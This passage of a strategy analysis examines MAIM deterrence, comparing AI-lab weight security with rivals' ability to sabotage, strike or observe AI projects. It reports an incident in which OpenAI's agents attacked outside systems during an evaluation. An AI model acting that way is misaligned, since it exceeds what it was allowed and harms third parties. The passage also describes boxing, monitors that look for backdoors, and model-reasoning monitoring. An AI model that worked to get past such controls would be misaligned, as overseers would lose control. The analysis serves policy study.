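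RAND's expert estimates give bribery and extortion each a 60–80% chance of success against a company with SL1 protection, whether the attacker is a criminal group (OC3) or an ordinary state operation (OC4). For OC5 attackers, the chance is more than 80%. Criminals and ordinary state operations are thus about equally dangerous here, so a programme that defeats criminals would probably defeat many state operations as well.

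The pattern is different for planting an agent among job applicants. OC3 attackers have at most a 20% chance of succeeding, OC4 attackers 40–60%, and OC5 attackers more than 80%. A laboratory that worried only about terrorists could largely ignore planted agents, which would leave superpowers a route to the weights that terrorists mostly lack.

However, Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommend making this route harder to use. They want governments to let laboratories vet applicants thoroughly, to share what intelligence agencies know about adversaries' methods of infiltration, and to pass on information about dismissed employees who pose a high security risk. Vetting may sometimes identify an ideologue, but intelligence about infiltration is useful mainly against foreign services. Following this part of their advice would exceed the limit they set and block some of the access that MAIM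 relies on.

Nevo would go further and screen AI staff in ways that could require changes to employment law, citing American nuclear regulation as a precedent. He also wants laboratories to harden every route to the weights, including those used by their own staff, so that nobody could copy or alter a model alone. This would stop a lone ideologue from leaking the weights or a lone recruit from corrupting them. A superpower would then need two or more recruits in the right positions, which is harder but not impossible for an intelligence service that can work on it for years.

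The expense and disruption of the higher levels give some reason to think that laboratories would not go past SL3 by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the protection of research insights on a parallel five-level scale, and found that a company could probably reach the third level and keep a recognisable corporate structure. The fourth and fifth levels involve isolated and shielded rooms, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company that adopted these measures would know they were drastic. But laboratories would lose this reason to stop at SL3 if a government ordered the measures or paid for them.

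A few security measures affect thieves more than saboteurs. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a company could announce that it has hidden backdoors in its weights, whether or not this is true. A foreign intelligence service would then have to worry that a stolen model could expose it to attack. The announcement would make theft less attractive without making the laboratory any harder to disrupt, so it would not weaken MAIM.

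### Security against a laboratory's own models

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats loss of control as a separate problem from theft and sabotage, but some of the remedies overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues consider an intelligence recursion ill-advised at present, but they list precautions for a project that attempts one anyway. One is "boxing", which restricts an AI's channels to the outside world. Developers could disconnect the data centre from outside networks so that the AI could not copy itself to other servers, and could confine it to an artificial environment. AI systems would also check one another's code and data for backdoors and suspicious instructions, and human reviewers would do a final check.

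A network that an AI cannot leave is also hard for foreign hackers to enter, and monitors that look for tampering by an AI may also find tampering by a foreign service. So the strategy recommends its strictest isolation for the project whose vulnerability matters most to MAIM. If two governments attempted an intelligence recursion, the more careful government's project would be harder to sabotage covertly.

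Isolating the network would not completely shut out a superpower. RAND estimates that OC3 and OC4 attackers both have a 20–40% chance of gaining digital access to an isolated network, while OC5 attackers have a 60–80% chance. Isolation therefore removes most of the advantage that a routine state operation has over a criminal one, but leaves top-priority operations with a good chance of getting in. This is roughly the situation at SL4, where deterrence depends on a few expensive operations that a rival has prepared well in advance.

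A rival might still welcome the isolation because it makes the project less likely to escape control. But it may also make the owner more likely to use the project for domination. Which danger matters more to a government would depend on how much it trusts the other side's engineers and leaders.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR investigated the incidents that August. The incidents show that a laboratory needs strong security against its own models even if no outsider is trying to get in. If laboratories went without that security for the sake of deterrence, they would increase the danger of losing control, which is one of the two dangers that deterrence is meant to reduce.

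### If AI makes attacks cheaper

RAND's budgets can be used to estimate how the gap would change if AI made attacks cheaper. If costs fell to a tenth, an attacker could do with $1 million what used to take $10 million. The table shows what each budget would then be worth at the old prices.

| Attacker | Original budget | Value if costs fall tenfold | Value if costs fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
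| OC1 | $1,000 | $10,000, equal to OC2 | $100,000, between OC2 and OC3 |
| OC2 | $10,000 | $100,000, between OC2 and OC3 | $1 million, equal to OC3 |
| OC3 | $1 million | $10 million, equal to OC4 | $100 million, between OC4 and OC5 |
| OC4 | $10 million | $100 million, between OC4 and OC5 | $1 billion, equal to OC5 |

The step from OC3 to OC4, which separates terrorists from states, is one of the smallest on the scale. A tenfold fall in costs would let a terrorist organisation buy what a routine state operation can buy today, but it would take a thousandfold fall to match a top-priority one.

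The step is somewhat larger when measured in staff time. If "several months" means six, an OC3 operation uses about five person-years and an OC4 operation uses 100. AI would have to make each attacker about 20 times as productive to close that gap, so a tenfold improvement would not be enough but a hundredfold one would. Even then, a terrorist group would still lack most of the methods that only states can use, such as legal cover, the power to intercept communications and the means to plant agents.

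It also matters whether AI helps all attackers equally. A superpower's top-priority operation starts with 1,000 times the budget of a terrorist one. If AI makes both ten times as effective, the ratio is still 1,000. The laboratory then has to move from SL3 to about SL4 to keep out the same terrorists, but a superpower can still get past the stronger defences. If AI makes the terrorists 100 times as effective and doesn't help the superpower, the ratio falls to ten, which leaves little room for a security level that stops the terrorists but not the superpower.

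The uneven case seems more likely for hacking skill, because states already employ experts and terrorist groups mostly do not. RAND adds that states reuse tools and access they have paid for, so each further attack is already cheap for them. But a superpower may have better models than the public, and far more chips to run them on.

A strategy should therefore specify which attackers a laboratory must keep out, and have somebody regularly check which measures that requires. A strategy that instead specified SL3, with the measures RAND listed in 2024, would become too weak against terrorists as attacks became cheaper.

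The best recent evidence on cost comes from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every completed run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a UK government body, had not deliberately planted any way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. No model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

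GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, a twentieth of the budget RAND allows an amateur. However, the conditions favoured the attacker. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model some extra access at the start. A laboratory at SL3 would have staff watching for intruders, and its defences would differ from those of an ordinary company.

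The test shows that a skilled intrusion can now cost very little, but calculating a multiplier for the table would also require knowing what human specialists would have charged for the same job. The test covered only hacking, while a real theft of weights might also involve bribery or physical entry.

Another evaluation suggests that AI has not yet matched the best human attackers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, tested the model on finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the "Elite" class. If that class resembles what top state operations require, AI is so far making attackers in the lower categories more capable without bringing them level with OC5.

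Criminals can normally use these models only with safeguards in place. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky. Neither safeguard restrains a thief who has a copy of the weights. The gap in hacking ability between terrorists and states therefore depends partly on weight security, because a terrorist group that stole one capable model could use it to attack the next laboratory.

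AI helps defenders too. A laboratory can use its newest model to find flaws in its own systems before outsiders have anything comparable. Nevo cites figures for companies in general, where the share using AI-powered systems to manage cybersecurity rose from 17% in May 2023 to 55% in August 2024. He still expects attackers to benefit sooner, because they can use a new tool at once, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate its introduction across critical systems. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

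Successful defence would create a problem for MAIM, because repairing a flaw shuts out superpowers as well as terrorists. A security level meant to stop only terrorists could let them in if attacks became cheaper, or shut out superpowers if defence became cheaper. The level would last only if somebody kept adjusting it, which would sometimes mean leaving a known flaw unrepaired. Few security teams would agree to that, and a terrorist might find the same flaw.

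### What laboratories now commit to

AI laboratories' first published security commitments were well below the level that either side of this debate recommends. Many frontier AI companies have voluntary frameworks that tie safeguards to what a model can do. In 2024, RAND observed that these frameworks often described the attackers a model should withstand but did not yet contain concrete plans for withstanding them. In 2025, Nevo noted that Google DeepMind planned SL2 protection, but found no commitment by OpenAI to specific security measures, even for models that would significantly increase the risk of biological or chemical terrorism.

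Nevo blames incentives for this. A company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or corrupts its model, and one that spends heavily on security may lose ground to competitors that do not. A laboratory is therefore more likely to fall short of SL3 than to exceed it. For most laboratories in 2025, this meant that the strategy's two recommendations did not yet conflict in practice.

OpenAI's more recent commitments focus on dangerous capabilities and on the behaviour of its own models. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that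 GPT-6 Astra had reached this threshold. OpenAI says it monitors everything Astra does, including its written reasoning, and requires it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it.

These measures address misuse and loss of control more directly than theft. They may still hinder a foreign intelligence service, since monitoring all of a model's activity could reveal that an outsider has hijacked or corrupted it. But a strategist cannot tell from a threshold based on a model's capabilities which attackers the laboratory intends to keep out. To compare a company's commitment with MAIM, a government would need the commitment to name a security level or class of attacker, as DeepMind's does in Nevo's account.

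Anthropic has gone further by delaying a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

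The delay is evidence against the assumption that competition will always keep security lax. Because the work comes before pretraining, it may also protect the training run, which is when covert sabotage could do the most damage. Whether this work weakens MAIM depends on which attackers the new standard is meant to stop. Six weeks of preparation is unlikely to keep a determined superpower out of Anthropic, given how long Nevo expects the tools for SL5 to take. But it could help considerably to bring a laboratory up to SL3, the level *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends.

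## Check which forms of sabotage survive better security

A laboratory that kept every intruder off its network would still need electricity, chips and a building, which a rival could attack or withhold without access to the weights. How much of MAIM survives better weight security therefore depends on what access each kind of attack requires and whether the attacks that are still possible do enough damage to deter anyone.

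### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses to a threatening AI project as a ladder, from the mildest to the most violent:

1. Espionage: intelligence agencies spy on a developer's communications, devices and facilities to learn what the project is doing.
2. Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers secretly degrade a training run, so that the finished model disappoints its makers, or cause chips to fail more often. Theft of weights is also on this rung.
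3. Overt cyberattack: hackers disrupt a data centre or the power plant that supplies it, or delete code, and the victim can see that somebody has attacked.
4. Physical attack: a state uses weapons against a data centre or its power plant.
5. Broader hostilities: a state attacks many data centres at once, or threatens assets unconnected with AI.

A state can start with mild sabotage and escalate only if its rival carries on. According to MIRI, this gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures are enough before trying harsher ones. Hendrycks and Khoja add that an early, limited attack can show a rival that it has crossed a line, if talks have failed to make that clear. All of these advantages depend on milder forms of sabotage being available.

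The ladder leaves out one important way to hold back a rival, withholding chips and other equipment. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Harris and Harris expect China to do something similar without announcing it. Chinese-made generators and transformers would take longer to reach American buyers while China's own projects got theirs first, and the buyers might blame the delays on high demand. A laboratory can't prevent this by improving its security. But a shortage acts slowly and affects planned data centres more than finished ones, which need only spare parts and upgrades.

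### What each protective measure blocks

The table rates how well six protective measures would block a superpower on each rung. The ratings are rough judgements, not test results, and "partly" covers anything from a modest obstacle to a serious one.

| Protective measure | Espionage | Covert sabotage | Overt cyberattack | Physical attack | Broader hostilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight access controls | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
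| Isolated networks | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Staff vetting | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Supply-chain checks | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Physical defence | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Dispersal over many sites | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Access controls, isolation, vetting and supply-chain checks together | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No | No |

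Access controls obstruct both spies and saboteurs, but they don't protect a power station. An isolated network keeps remote hackers away from the training run, but the electricity company runs its own network and may protect it less well. Vetting works against both recruited and planted insiders, though it has the same limits as any insider-threat programme.

Supply-chain checks are probably the weakest of the measures against China. Harris and Harris report that screening hardware on arrival helps, but is inadequate against an attacker that controls major parts of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control every step from mining raw materials to installing finished parts. Moving production to the United States or its allies would take years. Some covert sabotage could therefore remain possible even at a laboratory with trustworthy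 staff and secure software.

Guards and fences help against spies and covert saboteurs by keeping people out, but they don't stop missiles. In an analysis of the Gulf states, AGSI points out that security at Amazon's data centres is designed mainly to stop intruders, not drones. Protecting a data centre from air attack requires interceptors, a reinforced building or an underground site.

Dispersal makes each site less important, so a rival has to hit more of them to stop the project. But an attack on many data centres belongs on the top rung of the ladder. If a state spreads its project over ten sites, its rival may no longer be able to stop it with a single limited strike.

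### A more violent deterrent

Even if weight security were perfect, and nobody could copy or alter a model without permission, rivals could still stop a project by cutting its power, restricting its supply of chips or attacking it with missiles, so deterrence can survive. But apart from trade restrictions, the remaining attacks are more visible and more likely to kill people than the ones that security would prevent.

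Harris and Harris would welcome the greater visibility, because they want enough security that the United States could tell who was behind an attack and credibly threaten to retaliate. It is a drawback for MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues favour cyberattacks partly because some leave few signs and would cause little diplomatic trouble.

The threat of retaliation could make a rival's threat of sabotage less believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data centre to be even more dangerous. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, China's threat of sabotage would no longer restrain an American project.

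Hendrycks and colleagues call physical attacks "likely unnecessary" and recommend that states prepare more ways to disrupt AI projects by cyberattack, so that they don't have to resort to force. Their claim is plausible if laboratories stop at the medium level of security that their paper recommends. Each improvement beyond that level makes it less plausible, because better security rules out cyberattacks before other kinds of sabotage. Attacks on the power supply might remain as an intermediate option, but the targeted state can add backup power and cooling, and it would know at once that something had happened. So anyone who recommends protecting laboratories against the most capable states can't also assume that deterrence will stay mostly bloodless.

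The claim also assumes that cyberattacks do enough damage to replace force, but the best-known case gives only limited support for this.

### Stuxnet and later sabotage at Natanz

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged uranium enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a precedent for covert sabotage. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, and Lewis (2020) gives the worm as an example of malware that can infect such isolated systems.

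Stuxnet did modest damage. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, says that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Contemporary estimates support this figure. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had decommissioned and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. International inspectors had counted 8,692 installed in November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor, and 1,000 out of 8,692 is 11.5%. The percentage is uncertain because Albright and colleagues inferred the worm's role from an unusual number of breakages. Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway, so some of the 1,000 may have failed for other reasons.

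In a February 2011 follow-up analysis quoted by Iran Times, the same researchers judged that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme during 2010 and slowed its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. They concluded that destroying centrifuges by cyberattack may be harder than commonly thought. In a later article on Stuxnet, Lindsay similarly argues that the complexity of such weapons makes attack harder and defence more feasible than most people appreciate.

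The loss may still have hurt Iran more than the 11% figure suggests. The researchers estimated that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. It had deployed about 9,000, and had lost perhaps 1,000 to ordinary breakage and 1,000 to Stuxnet. That would leave enough for 1,000 to 4,000 more. AI developers also depend on hardware that is hard to replace, so destroying a tenth of a project's chips could do more damage than destroying a tenth of its software.

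Later sabotage at Natanz was physical. *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* (Zetter) reports that an explosion and fire in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened plant for assembling centrifuges. Another explosion in April 2021 disabled about 5,000 centrifuges, probably five times as many as Stuxnet did, but the estimated delay was short. *Natanz blast ‘likely took 5,000 centrifuges offline,’ though its progression is troublesome* (Lappin, 2021) reports an American security institute's estimate that the explosion set Iran back almost two months.

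In September 2025, about 15 years after Stuxnet, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme, which they described as ongoing. Their comparison supports the idea that outsiders can keep setting back a programme they fear. But it also suggests that one attack is rarely enough, and that attackers who begin with software may move on to explosives.

### Data centres hit in 2026

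War in the Gulf has since shown what physical attacks do to data centres. The United States and Israel launched air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against neighbouring states that host American forces. In early March, drones struck three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. AWS described structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting.

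The Nightly's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reported that satellite images showed damage to two of Amazon's sites in Bahrain in July, after Iran claimed to have fired missiles at the company's sites there. In mid-September, AWS said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). The company was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no completion date.

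The Emirati site is the better guide to recovery times, because Bahrain suffered two rounds of attack. The Emirati site had been out of action for more than six months, with no end in sight. This fits an estimate that Harris and Harris had earlier reported from a data centre's security chief, who put recovery from a cheap attack at six months, and possibly as long as a year. Many critical parts were on back-order for several years.

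AWS's customers recovered much faster than its data centres. Most had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to AWS's statement in Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Others lost data permanently. Copies help most when they are far away. AWS divides each region into separate groups of data centres so that one failure doesn't bring down the rest, but CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that this offers limited protection when an attacker hits several groups in the same region.

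Frontier AI projects would differ from the Gulf sites in some ways. Those sites ran ordinary cloud services in a war zone, where the threat of further strikes presumably made repairs harder. A business can move its website to almost any data centre, but a large training run needs a great many working advanced chips. One of Amazon's business partners told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. An AI laboratory that lost its main site might have nowhere to continue training, even if its weights were safe elsewhere.

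It is less clear whether the strikes deterred anyone. Soliman (2026) argued in May, in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, that Iran had wanted to make people hesitate over the Emirates' AI infrastructure and had failed. The later evidence is mixed. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* relays a report that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the one-fifth share it was expected to take of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. But G42, the Emirati firm leading the project, said in September that work was going ahead as planned.

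### Burying and dispersing data centres

The Emirates have apparently responded by redesigning the campus. In The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), four of the six people familiar with the plans who spoke to Reuters said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering air defences and putting some facilities underground or inside mountains. The strikes seem to have prompted hardening, which MAIM's supporters want states to avoid. A state whose AI project was maimed could likewise choose to protect it better instead of giving it up.

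Hendrycks and colleagues argue that building the largest AI data centres underground is impractical. They estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as a standard one, which adds several years. Total spending would rise to several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips. Cooling a giant supercomputer underground is difficult, and enlarging it tenfold later would be prohibitively difficult. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, use insiders or hackers afterwards, or threaten something else that the state values.

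The argument about cost has weakened since it was published. The first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus has a budget of $30 billion. At that price, all five gigawatts would cost about $150 billion above ground. Amazon alone planned capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, according to Haranas. A few hundred billion dollars would still be an enormous sum for one project, but a superpower that thought its survival was at stake could pay it.

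The argument about time is stronger. Builders started on the campus in 2025 and expected to have the first 200 megawatts running about a year later, in 2026. At the ratio Hendrycks and colleagues give, building that stage underground would take three to five years. Few governments in a close race would want to wait that long, and a rival would have years to respond. The Emirates expect to build the first phase largely as planned, with some added protection from air attack, and haven't said what the changes to the rest would cost.

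Strong weight security would also remove part of the case against burying data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a buried project would still face insiders and hackers, but a state that had met RAND's highest security level would have dealt with most of those. If it also buried its data centres, it would block most attacks on the first four rungs of the ladder. A rival could still interfere with construction and supplies, or threaten assets unconnected with AI. Threatening unconnected assets is deterrence by punishment, so MAIM would become a different kind of deterrent. MAIM therefore survives perfect weight security only while the largest data centres remain exposed above ground.

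Dispersing a project may be a more practical way to protect it than burying it. The passage on burial deals with one very large supercomputer, while the Emirati plan would spread the capacity over several smaller sites. Wildeford and Delaney expect advances in distributed training to make AI projects less dependent on particular buildings. If they are right, physical attack could become much less effective even against projects that stay above ground.

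### A corrupted training run and a lost site

Both critics and supporters of MAIM argue about whether sabotage stops a project or merely delays it. A simple example shows what the length of the delay depends on. Assume the following:

- A training run should take 100 days, and an attack begins on day 60.
- The developer has a clean copy of the model from day 60, stored at another location.
- After noticing corruption, the developer needs five days to find and remove the cause.
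- Moving the run to another site takes ten days.
- A destroyed site takes 180 days to return to service, which is at the short end of what the evidence from the Gulf suggests.

Apart from the 180 days, these numbers are only illustrative.

| What happens | Calculation | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notices corruption after one day | 1 + 5 | 6 days |
| The developer notices corruption after 20 days | 20 + 5 | 25 days |
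| The developer notices corruption only when the run ends | 40 + 5 | 45 days |
| The site is lost, and an equally large one is free | 10 | 10 days |
| The site is lost, and one half as large is free | 10 + 40 | 50 days |
| The site is lost, and no other is free | 180 | 180 days |

With a site half as large, the remaining 40 days of work take 80, which accounts for the extra 40 days.

How well corruption works depends almost entirely on how soon the developer notices it. Abecassis expects developers to notice early, because they track a model's performance meticulously during training. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so a disappointing result may not look suspicious. Better security strengthens Abecassis's argument, since controls that record every change to the weights would help reveal tampering.

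The delay from losing a site depends on the developer's spare capacity. If the developer has an equally good second site, a missile strike delays it less than a corruption that goes unnoticed for three weeks. If it has no second site, the strike delays it about seven times as long as the corruption would. Physical attacks are therefore not always more effective than covert ones, although they are always more dangerous.

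The clean copy matters in every case because, without it, a corruption found on day 80 or a strike on day 60 could force the developer to start over. But a developer that keeps extra copies to prepare for sabotage also has more copies to guard against theft.

An attacker could also strike repeatedly. Suppose hackers corrupt the run again after every 25 days of good work, and the developer takes 20 days to notice and five to repair the damage. Then only 25 of every 50 days are useful, and the project advances at half speed. If the developer notices after one day, 25 of every 31 days are useful, and the project advances at about 80% of full speed.

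These delays matter most when a project's lead is small. A 180-day delay could erase an American lead of six months, the lower end of Amodei's range, while a 25-day delay would only shorten it. If perfect weight security left China with only physical attack, China would lose the weaker of its two means of catching up, but also the one with less risk of war.

### Whether delay is enough to deter

Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined crisis, have produced results much like the half-speed project. Abecassis describes two, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both sides continued more slowly. He has yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development.

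He admits the sample is limited. A game's outcome also depends on how much damage its organisers let an attack do. The games are therefore better evidence that governments might keep trying despite sabotage than that sabotage would fail to stop them.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object in the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* that a state loses about as much by stopping voluntarily as by being sabotaged. This objection becomes harder to answer if sabotage only delays a project.

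A simple example shows when they are right. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 more to a state than giving up the bid. If sabotage ends the bid but does the state no other harm, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Now suppose sabotage also wastes buildings and chips worth 25. Trying is then a bad bet once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 80%, because at 80% the expected gain (20% of 100) equals the expected loss (80% of 25).

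If sabotage only delays the bid and leaves it with half its value, the state still expects 50 afterwards and loses only 25, so it comes out ahead even when sabotage is certain. Abecassis also thinks that delay alone would not deter a state that hopes for world dominance or fears subjugation, and that MAIM would have to threaten broader punishment. But he allows that cautious leaders might give up a bid because they were very likely to lose a huge investment, even if trying was worthwhile on average.

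Hendrycks and Khoja's reply about the cost of hardening and the push towards safer methods holds even if MAIM fails to stop a determined state. They add that escalating attacks would show such a state how seriously its rivals took its project, and they doubt that any state expecting this response would continue whatever the consequences.

This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM would be useless. It is less convincing as an argument that MAIM deters, because a state that continues at half speed has not been deterred. The case for deterrence is strongest where a rival is only a few months behind, because a delay might then let the rival catch up, and the bid would lose nearly all its value instead of half.

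The attacks that survive better weight security are more destructive, so they would do the state more harm, but the rival also has more to fear from launching them and is less likely to do so. Suppose that covert sabotage would have a 90% chance of destroying a bid and would impose a further loss of 25 on the state. That is enough to deter the state, because 90% exceeds the 80% threshold. Now suppose that security rules out covert sabotage, and that a missile strike would destroy the bid and impose a further loss of 100. The threshold falls to 50%, but the state will still go ahead if it sees only a 40% chance that its rival will dare to strike and succeed. Anyone who recommends very strong weight security and still relies on MAIM has to explain why a rival's threat to bomb a data centre would be believable.

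## Check what a rival can still observe

Before a government can threaten a dangerous AI project, it has to know which projects are dangerous. Otherwise it may let a bid for dominance go ahead, or attack an ordinary project by mistake. Better security keeps out spies as well as saboteurs, so a government might still be able to strike a data centre but no longer be able to tell whether the project there is dangerous.

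### Signs that security can and cannot hide

A laboratory can't easily hide its buildings, electricity use or chip purchases. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that satellites could easily spot a government superintelligence project in the American desert. Rivals can also track spending. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

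These signs show how large an AI company is, but not what its computers are doing. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. Frontier laboratories used less than half of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), though the estimates of their share are tentative. A large data centre is therefore weak evidence of a frontier project, and even weaker evidence of a bid for dominance.

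A frontier laboratory can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one day and to develop a successor model the next. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives two example disclosures, one in which research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's computing power and one in which it takes 20%. Satellite images might not show the difference. Dean and Larsen would distinguish the two cases using the company's own logs of every job, but they think the basic version of their method is too easy to cheat to verify a slowdown. With extra checks, they think the error could fall to about 6%.

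| Sign | Can security hide it? | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power supply | Hardly | The largest project the site could support |
| Chip purchases and spending | Partly | How fast a company is expanding |
| Division of computing power between research and customers | Yes | Whether the company is concentrating on a successor model |
| Research methods | Yes | How much the company can get out of its chips, and how to do the same |
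| Unreleased models and test results | Yes | How far the company has actually got |
| Share of research done by AI | Yes | How close the company is to an intelligence recursion |

Unreleased models can be much more capable than released ones. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which has charts of a kind that he says laboratories rarely share. The charts include three internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rival that had judged Anthropic only by its released models would have underestimated its capabilities.

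Intelligence recursion, the activity that MAIM is mainly meant to deter, is also hard to see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work, so it was not an intelligence recursion. But a rival watching for one would want to know this figure and could not get it from photographs of buildings.

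### Judging progress from hardware

Kaplan's article gives outside analysts reason to be cautious about inferring a model's abilities from the computing power used to train it. He writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. He also says that recent gains in capability have come mainly from better algorithms rather than more chips.

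A rough calculation shows how small such a project could look. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum, then 25,000 chips perform 10¹⁹ per second and reach 10²⁶ operations in 116 days. Those 25,000 chips are one in every 800 of the 20 million in Epoch AI's estimate. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw 35 megawatts, roughly a sixth of the power of the planned first stage of the Abu Dhabi campus.

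In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov, who follows the subject closely, cut his guess for the hardware behind one generation of Claude models from about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed. Nesov was more cautious. Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's next large model will need about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which is 15 times as many as in the calculation above and would be harder to hide.

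Regulators who set thresholds by computing power have the same difficulty. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations did not cover the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold one-tenth as high. A government that lowered its own alarm threshold in the same way would catch more dangerous projects but also have to sort through many more harmless ones.

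New methods don't always need much hardware either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computing power used to develop each. It suggests that caps on computing power alone would be unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. An important discovery could therefore come from a laboratory with an unremarkable-looking data centre.

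A rival can still learn something from a company's hardware. Kaplan himself calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. If a company quadruples its research computing while labour stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9. A sudden build-up of chips is therefore a reasonable cause for concern, although the rival can't see how many of them go to research.

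### Arnold's four problems

In August 2025, Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM depends on a clearer view of rival projects than governments are likely to have. He identified four problems:

1. **Misleading signs.** Chips, data centres and computing power are unreliable guides to progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much.
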